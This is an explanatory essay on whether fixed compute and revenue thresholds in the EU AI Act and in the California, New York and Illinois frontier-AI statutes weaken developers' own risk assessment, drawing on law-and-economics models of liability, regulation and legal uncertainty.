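# Do fixed compute or capability thresholds in AI law reduce developers' own risk assessment?

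## The question, and how AI laws draw their lines

Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and Europe have written a small set of rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. The rules concern catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or mounting a cyberattack that no person is directing. A legislature that wants developers to look for these risks has to decide which developers to cover. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all do this at least partly with a numerical threshold.

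Compute thresholds count the additions and multiplications used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The European threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the threshold in the three American states is ten times as high, at 10^26. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the usual reasons for choosing this measure. More training computation tends to produce a more capable model, and the amount is easy to measure and verify. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, so they know early whether the law will apply. The paper also notes that computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that the measure becomes less reliable as engineers learn to get more capability out of less computation.

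Other proposals would require developers to take reasonable care and leave the courts to decide what that means. The question is whether developers who know exactly where a numerical threshold lies assess their own risks less carefully than they would under such a duty. Risk assessment here means the work a developer does to find out what harm its model could cause, beyond what a law specifically requires. Direct evidence is scarce because the laws are new. California's took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's takes effect a year later, and the main duties in Illinois begin in 2028. For now, much of the evidence on how people respond to fixed thresholds has to come from other regulated fields.

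### A speed limit and a duty of care

A traffic code usually contains both kinds of law. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a bright-line rule, a legal test fixed in advance that a driver, a police officer or a camera can apply without judgement. "Drive with due care" is an open standard, a legal test whose content courts settle case by case, often after a crash. A driver knows the speed limit before she sets out, but it is crude, since 50 is too fast on ice and needlessly slow on an empty road at dawn. The duty of care suits all roads and weather, but she learns exactly what it requires only when a judge decides. If she is nervous, she may drive much more slowly than any judge would have required.

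Most traffic codes keep both a speed limit and a general duty to drive carefully, so a driver doing 45 in fog past a school can obey a limit of 50 and still break the law. She would breach a residual duty, which is a general duty of care that still applies to people who are below a line or have met a specific rule. A legislature could remove that duty by barring lawsuits against drivers who kept to the limit. That would be a safe harbour, a stated set of conditions that protects anyone who meets it from liability or from a further duty. A milder measure would treat anyone driving above 50 as careless unless she proves that the road was empty and the speed harmless. This is a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that the law draws from a fact unless someone proves otherwise.

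AI laws mostly use scope thresholds, which decide who owes a duty, while another provision decides what the duty is. For example, if a traffic code requires every lorry above 3.5 tonnes to pass a yearly brake test, the weight is a scope threshold. AI laws can set these thresholds by compute or by capability. A compute threshold is a number of training operations, while a capability threshold is something a model can do, such as give substantial help with a biological weapon. Counting operations is easier, but testing for capability measures the danger more directly. Someone has to do that testing before anyone knows whether a model meets a capability threshold.

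### How a line could weaken assessment, or cause it

A fixed line could reduce developers' own risk assessment in four ways, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

Developers whose models fall below a legal threshold may stop assessing their risks, and not necessarily out of cynicism. A safety team with limited hours works on the models that the law covers, and after a while colleagues begin to assume that the other models aren't dangerous.

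A developer may also deliberately keep a model below the threshold, by training it with slightly less computation or by counting the computation in a favourable way. Economists call the resulting pattern bunching, an excess of firms, loans or models just on the favourable side of a regulatory threshold. Bunching alone does not prove that developers do less risk assessment. A developer that cuts its training run by a tenth to stay below the threshold avoids a legal duty, but its model is about as dangerous as the one it planned. Whether it then tests that model less is a separate question, and the answer is harder to observe.

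Developers above the threshold may do only what the statute lists. If a law names ten topics for a safety document, a company might write ten chapters and leave out any hazard the drafters failed to imagine. How much this weakens risk assessment depends on what the company would have done without the list. If it had planned to examine only two hazards, the list improves its assessment.

If a company can defend itself against a lawsuit by showing that it complied with the rule, testing beyond what the rule requires brings it little legal benefit. Extra testing may even hurt its case, because a record that the company knew of a danger helps the person suing it.

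All of these apply only if the developer would have assessed its risks anyway, and many firms might not have. For those firms, a threshold can prompt assessment that would not otherwise have happened, because it gives a compliance officer a definite requirement to cite when a launch date is close and leaves managers less room to decide that a vague duty probably applies to someone else. The California legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025, a copy of the statute kept in a database of AI legislation). A threshold can displace much voluntary assessment only where developers already do a lot of it.

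Unlike an open standard, a fixed threshold at least gives researchers a cut-off they can use to study its effects. They can use a natural experiment, which compares otherwise similar cases on either side of a legal or practical cut-off instead of assigning cases at random. Two lenders or two factories just above and just below a threshold are alike in most respects except the law that applies to them.

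### Where 10^26 came from, and the two halves of SB 1047

The American number first appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order placed reporting requirements on companies developing "dual-use foundation models". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the order's two definitions of these models. The main one required judgement and covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that showed, or could easily be modified to show, high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order told the Department of Commerce to turn this into technical conditions and update them regularly. Until the department did so, a placeholder definition covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more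 than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, which makes sense if a small specialised model can be dangerous in biology. None of the three state laws has a counterpart to this threshold, and all three cover only models that their developers trained on broad data and designed for general use.

California's first attempt at a statute used the larger figure, 10^26 operations. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) passed both chambers in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In the version the state Senate passed that May, a "covered model" was one trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough computation that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024 on common benchmarks. The final version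 replaced the performance test with a cost requirement, so a model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The developer would reasonably estimate this cost using average cloud prices. A model made by further training a covered model also counted if that training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computation figures, but only a new statute could have changed the $100 million.

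The change from "either" to "both" reversed how the definition's coverage would shift over time. According to the Institute for Law & AI paper, the May version guarded against missing capable models that used little computation, while the final version guarded against catching inexpensive models that used a lot. The change also affected how much a developer had to know about its own model. Under the May version, a company with a model at half the computation threshold would have had to ask how well the model was likely to perform before concluding that the law did not apply. Under the final version, it could have reached that conclusion from a cloud provider's invoice. If thresholds do lead developers below them to stop assessing their models, the final version made it easier to do so.

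The final version of SB 1047 required developers above its threshold to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The bill thus used a bright-line rule to decide who was covered and an open standard to define what they had to do. The familiar choice between rules and standards fits AI law badly because lawmakers make it twice, once for coverage and once for duties. Ordinary negligence law uses a standard for both, since anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable danger must take reasonable care. Executive Order 14110 reversed SB 1047's arrangement. Its main definition left room for judgement about who was covered, but the reports they had to file were fairly definite. Evidence that firms manoeuvre to stay under a coverage threshold therefore bears on where to put the line and how to measure it, but does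 not settle whether developers above it should face a checklist or a duty of care.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) began with a similar combination, covering models that passed both a 10^26 test and a $100 million test for the cost of computation, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The 2025 text from the New York State Senate required developers' testing to establish whether a model posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 with a memorandum complaining that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". This is the classic complaint against standards, that the people bound by them cannot tell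 what to do. Hochul had already agreed changes with the legislature, and the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the unreasonable-risk test with California's list of duties.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's second attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. An analysis for the California State Assembly called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and described its approach as light-touch, with transparency as the means to safety. The law sets one threshold for training compute and another for revenue. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold just by splitting training into stages. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. A "large frontier developer"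 is one whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The duties fall very unevenly on the two tiers. The table follows AGORA's copy of SB 53. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds and divide the duties in much the same way.

| Duty under SB 53 | Model at or below 10^26 | Above 10^26, revenue up to $500 million | Above 10^26, revenue over $500 million |
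|---|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk | No | No | Yes |
| Publish basic facts when releasing a model (intended uses, languages, restrictions) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments at release | No | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of any assessment of risk from internal use | No | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | No, though frontier developers are encouraged to | Yes | Yes |
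| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civil penalty for a breach | None | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

A company in the middle column, with a model far above 10^26 and revenue of $400 million, must publish a web address, a release date and a few other details, but the statute does not require it to assess catastrophic risk. It faces no civil penalty under the frontier-developer chapter if it breaks the duties it does have. The duty to assess therefore depends on revenue as much as on computation. Revenue has no obvious connection with what a model can do, but it does indicate who can afford the assessment. The legislature said as much in its findings, where it wrote of avoiding burdens on "smaller companies behind the frontier".

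SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches ten matters, including how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards based on those assessments, uses outside assessors, and manages risk from models that it uses only internally. The statute leaves the content to the company and sets no capability thresholds itself. It does require the company to comply with its framework, review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. A thorough framework therefore creates a more demanding legal duty than a thin one, which gives companies an incentive to write thin ones. In May 2026 a New York senator introduced a bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 10456* (2026), that would set minimum standards for large developers' frameworks.

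The definitions still contain open standards. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by numbers (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident) and partly by conduct, such as a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evading its developer's control. But the risk must also be "foreseeable and material", and a company has to use judgement to decide what it can foresee. SB 53's findings add that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, and New York's findings contain almost the same sentence. Neither legislature turned the phrase into an operative duty.

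The amended RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, mostly imposes stricter procedures than California's law. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the ten topics, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. The developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, whereas California allows 15 days after discovery. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers in New York, will run the scheme and has broad power to make rules under it, so the duties may become more specific.

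Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, adds an annual independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out this audit as the significant step beyond the other two states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027 and publish a framework from 1 January 2028. They must also hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after first qualifying as large, if that is later. The developer and auditor may not hold a financial interest in each other, the developer may not make payment depend on the result, and the auditor gets access to unredacted documents.

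The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework section of the Act, on any material deviations, and on the company's internal controls. Because the audit checks a company against its own commitments, a company that follows a narrow framework should pass. The audit makes it harder to publish a framework and then ignore it, which is a real improvement over relying on the company's word, but it does little about hazards the framework omits. Expecting an audit every year also gives a company some reason to keep its written commitments modest.

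### The European presumption

The European Union's AI Act classifies general-purpose models by capability and uses training compute as evidence of it. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model counts as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with appropriate technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have such capabilities. The Commission can amend this figure, and must do so when necessary, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware.

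The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the procedure. A provider (the Act's word for the company that places a model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition or learning that its model will meet it. The recital explaining this rule, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, singles out the computation threshold because developers plan training runs well ahead. The provider may argue in its notification that the model, "exceptionally", does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument insufficiently substantiated, the classification stands. The Commission may also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A provider may ask it to reconsider such a designation only after six months and only with new reasons.

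This affects what a developer gains by assessing its own model. In the American states, evidence that a model is harmless does not release a large developer from the duties that apply above the threshold, and evidence of danger does not extend those duties to a model below it. In Europe both kinds of evidence count. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 require a provider who contests the presumption to argue from the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), so the provider has to assess the model. If a model trained with 5 × 10^24 floating-point operations, which is below the threshold, turns out to have high-impact capabilities, it meets the condition in Article 51 and its provider must notify the Commission. But the Act does not oblige the provider to run the tests that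 would reveal this, and a company that would rather not be classified has a reason not to run them. The main safeguard is the Commission's power to designate a model, which is useful only so far as the Commission can learn about a model that its own provider has not examined closely.

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model, above or below the threshold, to produce technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Open-source models that carry no systemic risk are exempt from some of these duties. The documentation must describe the tests the provider ran and the results of evaluation. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the provider to run evaluations, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The provider must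 also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The duty to "assess and mitigate systemic risks" is an open-ended standard. Like SB 1047, the EU law uses a numerical threshold to decide which models such a standard covers, but the EU can depart from the threshold for an individual model.

### Filters and acceptance tests

A threshold can serve as a filter or as an acceptance test, even if the number is the same. An airport metal detector is a filter, because a passenger who sets it off gets a closer look, but passing without an alarm doesn't prove a passenger harmless. A legal limit on lead in drinking water is an acceptance test, because water under the limit may go to the tap. An oversensitive filter wastes some inspectors' time, so it makes sense to set a filter low and let the inspection sort out the false alarms. No further check follows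 an acceptance test, so setting it wrongly lets the harm through.

The compute thresholds in all four laws are filters. None of the laws forbids models above its threshold or declares models below it safe. California's legislature wrote in its findings that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and may need further legislation. The European threshold works more like a filter than the American ones because it is ten times lower and open to rebuttal. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It must aim to keep "frontier model" at the frontier of development, and consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria suit a filter but don't measure danger. As the field advances, a threshold that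 follows the frontier will exclude models more capable than the ones that worried the legislature in 2025.

Acceptance tests enter these laws separately from compute thresholds. When a company's framework allows a model below its biological-weapons threshold to be released with ordinary safeguards, the company is using that capability threshold, which it set itself, to decide that a risk is acceptable. SB 1047 would also have included an acceptance test, but as an open standard of whether the remaining risk was unreasonable. A developer who treats a compute threshold as an acceptance test has misread the law, and developers below the threshold would have to make that mistake to stop looking for risks.

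### What remains below each line

A provider whose model falls below Europe's 10^25 threshold still has documentation duties, may still have the model designated, and remains liable under national law if it injures someone. The American states' frontier statutes impose almost nothing below 10^26, but California's whistleblower protection is an exception that matters for risk assessment. It covers employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and for this purpose the statute's definition of catastrophic risk extends to any foundation model. Such an employee can therefore report a danger in a model below the threshold if the company has another model above it.

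Other law still applies alongside these statutes. SB 53 provides that its duties add to those under other law and do not remove any other obligation or limit any existing right or remedy. The amended RAISE Act has the same clause, as did the Illinois bill in the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, the version printed before final passage. The most important of these other obligations comes from negligence law, under which a person who fails to take reasonable care and thereby causes foreseeable injury must pay for it. Negligence law has no compute threshold. A developer at 9 × 10^25 operations is therefore in about the same position as every American developer before 2026. It is already subject to the open standard that critics of fixed thresholds want, though in a weaker form than SB 1047 proposed. Courts apply negligence law only after someone has been harmed and sued, and it does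 not require anyone to publish a risk assessment or show one to a regulator beforehand.

The same clauses affect whether a developer can use compliance as a defence. Some federal bills and state AI statutes offer developers a safe harbour from liability, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act offer only a narrower protection. If a state office designates a federal incident-reporting regime as equivalent, a developer that meets the federal rules also meets the state's reporting duty. Illinois allows this substitution for its whole Act, provided that the federal regime also requires independent audits. Neither arrangement protects a developer against an injured claimant. New York rules out private lawsuits for breach of the RAISE Act itself, as the engrossed Illinois bill did for SB 315, so the claimant would have to argue negligence. The developer would no doubt produce its published framework and, in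 Illinois, its clean audit. American courts generally treat compliance with a statute as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence, and no legislature has settled how much weight a jury would give to a framework that the defendant wrote.

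## What economic theory predicts

Economists who study accident law usually assume that a company takes a precaution only if it costs less than the company expects to pay without it. If so, whether a fixed threshold weakens an AI developer's own risk assessment depends on what the developer stands to lose when its model causes harm.

### Who works out what the law requires

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules differ from standards in that someone works out what the law should require before people act, rather than afterwards. To write a useful rule on testing for biological-weapons risk, a legislature must learn in advance which tests work. If it requires only reasonable care, it can skip that work, but every developer then has to estimate what a court would expect, and the court has to study the matter itself if a case arrives.

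The choice between a rule and a standard therefore depends largely on how often the conduct occurs. Suppose a legislature would have to spend 40 units of money to work out the right precautions for a class of AI models, while under a standard each developer would spend 2 on its own answer. Leaving court costs aside, the rule becomes cheaper once developers have released more than 20 such models. Thousands of drivers take the same bend every day, so it makes sense to study the bend once and put up a sign. But few companies train models near 10^26 operations, the models differ from one another, and a study made this year may be out of date next year. This argument therefore favors a standard more strongly for frontier AI than for roads.

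Kaplow's other main consideration favours rules, because people can look up a rule more easily than they can predict what a court will decide. Their conduct is therefore more likely to reflect a rule that already exists than a standard that a court will fill in later. He also separates when a law's content is set from how detailed it is. The 10^26 threshold catches some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones because it is simple. A legislature could fix a far more detailed test in advance, and a court could apply "reasonable care" crudely.

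Kaplow counts the investigation that a standard forces on each developer as a cost. For AI, that investigation is partly what the public wants, so a law that spares developers from it isn't clearly better. But a vague standard may also lead to the wrong kind of investigation. A developer unsure what reasonable care means can hire lawyers to predict how a court would rule or testers to find out what its model can do. Only the testing assesses the risk, and a rule can require it directly.

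### When it pays a developer to look

Suppose a developer is about to release an AI model that has a one-in-ten chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model will cause harm of 100 unless the developer fixes it, which costs 5. An assessment costing 2 will reveal whether the model is dangerous. These figures are invented to make the incentives easy to follow, and the real probabilities may be far lower.

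Releasing the model without assessing it carries a one-in-ten chance of harm of 100, so the expected harm is 10. Fixing it without assessing it costs 5. Assessing it first costs 2, plus another 5 in the one case in ten where the assessment finds a danger, for an average of 2.5. Society does best if the developer assesses the model first, because the developer then fixes it only when it is dangerous.

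Under strict liability, a developer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Its costs are then the same as society's, so it assesses the risk. Shavell (1992) examined this incentive in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, and his result for strict liability holds well beyond these numbers, because an injurer who pays for all the harm gains exactly what society gains from an investigation.

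Suppose the law has a compute threshold and this model falls below it. If the threshold only decides who must publish a safety framework, and liability continues as before, doing nothing still costs the developer 10, so it still assesses the risk. If being below the threshold is a complete defence, doing nothing costs the developer 0, and it has no financial reason to spend 2 on an assessment. Even if the threshold is 10^26 in both cases, only the defence removes the financial incentive to assess.

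American courts would more often apply negligence law. Whether that encourages a developer to assess its model's risks depends on how the court treats a developer that skipped the assessment. If the court holds that a reasonable developer would have run it, skipping it is itself negligent. The developer then expects to pay 10 if it does nothing, so it will prefer to spend 2.5. The result is the same if the court judges the developer by how dangerous the model actually was, regardless of what the developer knew.

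A court might instead judge the developer's precautions only by what it actually knew. In the original example, this rule still gives the developer a reason to assess. If it knows only that there is a one in ten chance of danger, it faces expected harm of 10 and a fix costing 5, so a reasonable developer would fix the model without assessing it. Assessing is a cheaper way to avoid being negligent. But suppose the chance of danger is one in twenty-five. Expected harm is then 4, less than the cost of the fix, so an ignorant developer can reasonably do nothing and owes nothing if the harm occurs. An assessment would still be worthwhile for society, at an average cost of 2.2 against expected harm of 4. But the developer would pay that 2.2 and lose the defence that its ignorance gives it at no cost.

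Negligence law gives developers a reason to investigate a model's risks if courts treat a failure to investigate as careless or judge developers by the model's true danger. If courts consider only what developers knew, developers have a reason to investigate only when the risk they already know about is high enough to require an expensive precaution. Otherwise, ignorance is cheaper, even without a statutory threshold. An open standard therefore reliably encourages investigation only if courts apply it in one of the first two ways, although its defenders sometimes assume that it always does.

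### How vague standards affect care

A developer choosing its precautions cannot be sure how a court will judge them. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) analyses how a profit-maximising company behaves when it must act before it knows where a court will set the standard. A careless company may escape liability if the court is lenient, which weakens the incentive to take care. But taking more care also raises the company's chance of paying no damages at all, which strengthens that incentive. An uncertain standard can therefore lead companies to take too little care or too much.

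They put this in terms of how risky a company's conduct is, which they call x. L(x) is the harm the company should expect to cause, and F(x) is the chance that a court will hold conduct that risky to be unlawful. At x\*, the level of risk that is best for society, the company's net gain from taking slightly more risk is

(1 − F(x\*)) · L′(x\*) − F′(x\*) · L(x\*)

where the prime marks the rate at which a quantity rises with x. The part before the minus sign is the additional harm that the company expects others to bear because the court may excuse it. The part after the minus sign is the increase in the company's chance of being liable, multiplied by the whole of the damages. If the result is positive the company takes too much risk, and if it is negative the company takes more care than the harm justifies.

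A slightly careless company may have to pay for the entire accident. If courts charged it only for the additional harm its carelessness caused, the term after the minus sign would disappear and uncertainty could only reduce care. Calfee and Craswell note that courts sometimes award full damages when the level of care affects the probability of an accident, which would often be true of accidents caused by an AI model.

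For uncertainty to encourage extra care, some harm must also remain after a company has behaved properly. In the example so far none does, because the assessment catches every dangerous model, so uncertainty can only discourage the developer from assessing. Suppose instead that an ordinary assessment misses one dangerous model in five, leaving expected harm of 2. A more exhaustive assessment would cost another 1.2, including the additional repairs, and would halve the remaining harm to 1. Society would be worse off, since 1.2 would be spent to prevent harm of 1. But suppose a court would find the developer negligent seven times in ten after an ordinary assessment and only one time in ten after an exhaustive one. The exhaustive assessment would then reduce the developer's expected payment from 1.4 to 0.1. That saving of 1.3 exceeds the extra cost of 1.2, so the developer would choose the exhaustive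 assessment. If the chances were three in ten and two in ten, it would save only 0.4 and would choose the ordinary assessment.

A developer's incentive to do more testing depends on how much that testing would improve its prospects in court. This could encourage poor testing practices, because extensive documentation that impresses a jury may help the developer as much as a test that finds a problem.

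Calfee and Craswell show that a vague standard can do harm even if courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient. They describe a plausible case in which companies are quite likely to take too much care even though the possible standards are spread evenly around the ideal one. Making a vague standard stricter can also lead a company that is well short of it to take less care, because a little more care may no longer do much to improve its chances of avoiding liability.

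Companies that know exactly what a standard requires will do that much and no more. This is ideal if lawmakers have set the standard at the right level. If it is too low, companies have no legal reason to exceed it, whereas a vague standard of about the same average strictness might have pushed some of them further. This is the best theoretical case against bright-line rules for what developers must do, and it is strongest where lawmakers know little about the hazard. The argument assumes that a company that meets the rule is no longer liable.

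Other work on uncertainty gives more support to clear law. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, studies companies that choose between legal positions with different chances of surviving a challenge. It finds that companies tend to take more compliant positions when there is less uncertainty, and that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time, as advisers learn how much their clients can get away with. A regulator can counter this decline by clarifying the law or by emphasizing that it is still ambiguous.

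Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* explains why big companies so often ask for clear rules. More uncertainty may make a company slightly more or less careful, but it reduces profits either way, because a regulator becomes more likely to object to the company's choices. Large, well-advised corporations will even accept less favourable rules in exchange for clarity. A developer's preference for a bright-line rule is therefore poor evidence that it plans to be less careful under one.

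### Developers who would not pay for the harm

Liability gives the developer in the example a reason to assess risk only if it expects to pay for the harm. Suppose its assets are worth 20. It can't pay more than that, whatever a court awards, so its expected cost of doing nothing is a tenth of 20, or 2. Assessing costs 2.5, so the developer doesn't assess. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A rich developer would also skip the assessment if a court would find negligence only one time in five, or if only one victim in five could trace the harm to its source and sue.

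If the developer expects to pay an amount D whenever a dangerous model it hasn't fixed causes harm, assessing is cheaper than doing nothing when 2 is less than 0.1 × (D − 5), which means when D is more than 25. Liability can therefore weaken considerably without changing the decision. A developer that expects to pay 30 will assess, as will one that expects to pay 100, but one that expects to pay less than 25 will not.

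Rare and very large accidents make the problem worse. Suppose the harm is 10,000 and the chance of danger is one in a thousand, so that the expected harm is still 10. The developer will now assess only if it has more than 2,005 at stake. If 100 in the example stands for $1 billion, the amount of damage that counts as catastrophic under SB 53, the accident would cost $100 billion, and a developer with $20 billion in assets would have slightly too little at stake for liability to make it assess. Liability alone therefore does least to encourage assessment of catastrophic risks, which are the risks AI laws are most meant to get developers to assess.

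Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, set out what regulation can add. In his analysis a company spends x on care and has a probability p(x) of an accident causing harm h. Its assets are y, and victims sue with probability q. Liability leads it to minimise

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

so it takes less care than it should whenever q is below 1 or the harm is larger than its assets. Regulation avoids both weaknesses because the company must meet the required level of care before it may operate. But the regulator cannot see how dangerous each company is and has to set a single level for all of them, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous.

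Shavell then applies regulation and liability together. Each company takes the greater of the care the regulator requires and the care it would have taken from fear of liability alone. So a regulatory minimum can make some companies more careful but cannot make any less careful, as long as their liability stays the same. Shavell notes that the law generally did leave liability unchanged.

In his numerical example, the harm that companies would cause in an accident is spread evenly from $10,000 to $100,000. A regulator acting alone should require each company to spend $86.12 on care. If victims can also sue and do so nine times in ten, and companies have assets of $80,000, the best minimum falls to $70. That minimum binds only companies that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm, while liability induces the rest to spend more. If assets are $60,000 and victims sue half the time, the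 best minimum returns to $86.12 and liability does not induce any company to spend more.

The $70 figure is right only because liability gives companies a reason to take more care than the requirement demands. If a legislature later made compliance a defence, every company could stop at $70, and the most dangerous ones would fall furthest short of the care they should take. A light requirement that makes sense alongside liability may be far too weak to replace it.

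Whether the law should rely more on liability or on regulation depends on the activity. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. For AI, these conflict. Developers usually know more than regulators about their own models, which favours liability. But the possible harm may exceed what developers own, and a victim of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never learn that an AI model contributed, which favours regulation. Requiring developers to assess their models' risks is a reasonable response to this conflict, because the regulator can impose the requirement without knowing how dangerous each model is.

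Suppose the law requires an assessment and the developer pays a penalty if it skips one. With assets of 20, doing nothing now costs the developer 2 plus the penalty, while assessing still costs 2.5, so any penalty above 0.5 makes it assess. The table gives its costs in each case.

| Developer's position | Do nothing | Fix blindly | Assess, and fix if dangerous | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for all harm | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | Assess |
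| Below a line that gives no defence | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | Assess |
| Below a line that gives a complete defence | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | Do nothing |
| Assets of only 20 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | Do nothing |
| Court finds negligence one time in five | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | Do nothing |
| Assets of 20, penalty of 1 for not assessing | 3 | 6 | 2.5 | Assess |

The penalty needed is small because liability still gives the developer most of the incentive to run the assessment. It must be larger if the regulator might miss the breach. If officials would catch one omission in four, for example, it has to exceed 2 rather than 0.5. If 100 stands for $1 billion, even a penalty of 0.5 is $5 million, which is above California's maximum of $1 million per violation. This comparison depends heavily on the cost of an assessment. If it cost a tenth as much, or $2 million at this scale, the developer would run it without any penalty.

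A duty to assess may also fail to make the model safer. Suppose the developer has assets of 20 and a court would find negligence only one time in five. Even if the developer knew its model was dangerous, it would expect to pay only 4 in damages, which is less than the 5 that the fix costs. A large enough penalty for skipping the assessment would make the developer run it, but the developer would still release the dangerous model. The law would have to require the developer to act on the results, or make ignoring them more expensive, which publication might do. If a published summary raised the chance of a negligence finding to one in two, the developer would expect to pay 10 and would fix the model.

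A compliance defence has opposite effects on rich and poor developers. Suppose a statute lists a test that costs 1 and catches half of all dangerous models, and protects from liability any developer that runs it and fixes what it finds. The test and fixes cost the developer 1.25 on average and leave the public with expected harm of 5. A rich developer that would otherwise have run the full assessment switches to the listed test, and the total cost to society rises from 2.5 to 6.25. The poor developer, with assets of 20, would otherwise have done nothing. It now runs the listed test, and the total falls from 10 to 6.25. Whether such a defence reduces assessment overall depends on which kind of developer is more common.

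By the same arithmetic, a fully liable developer saves only paperwork by bunching just below a line that gives no defence. A developer with assets of 20 saves 0.5 by staying below a line that triggers a required assessment, so it will trim its training run if the lost performance is worth less than 0.5 to it. If the line gives a complete defence, even the fully liable developer saves 2.5 by staying below it. The developers bunched below a line may therefore include many that would not have assessed their models anyway.

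### What the example leaves out

Besides having to pay a court award, a developer may lose customers, staff and investors after an accident. A company with a complete legal defence would still assess its risks if it expected an accident to reduce the value of its business by more than 25, a quarter of the harm to the public. A loss that large is plausible for a firm whose reputation is its main asset, but much less so for an unknown one. Reputation can also give a developer with limited assets more reason to assess. A developer with assets of 20 and a business worth another 10 has 30 to lose, so it assesses. However bad the accident, though, it cannot lose more than that 30.

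Competition mostly discourages assessment, because testing takes time. For a developer that expects to pay 30 if a dangerous model does harm, doing nothing costs 3 and assessing costs 2.5. The developer would skip the assessment if the delay lost it more than 0.5 in sales to a faster rival. If a law requires the same assessment of every competitor, all of them are delayed and the disadvantage mostly disappears. A threshold reduces the disadvantage only among developers above it, and a developer just above it may still be competing with one just below.

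Developers also test models for reasons unrelated to liability. Suppose the assessment reveals faults that would have annoyed customers, and finding them is worth 1.5 to the developer. The net cost of the assessment is then 0.5, and even the developer with assets of 20 will run it. The strength of this commercial motive depends on the hazard. A company will measure how well its model writes software whatever the law requires, and it will learn something from those results about the model's use in cyberattacks. It has much less commercial reason to find out whether the model could help someone culture a pathogen. With a complete defence, the developer might learn of the danger and still have no financial reason to spend 5 on the fix.

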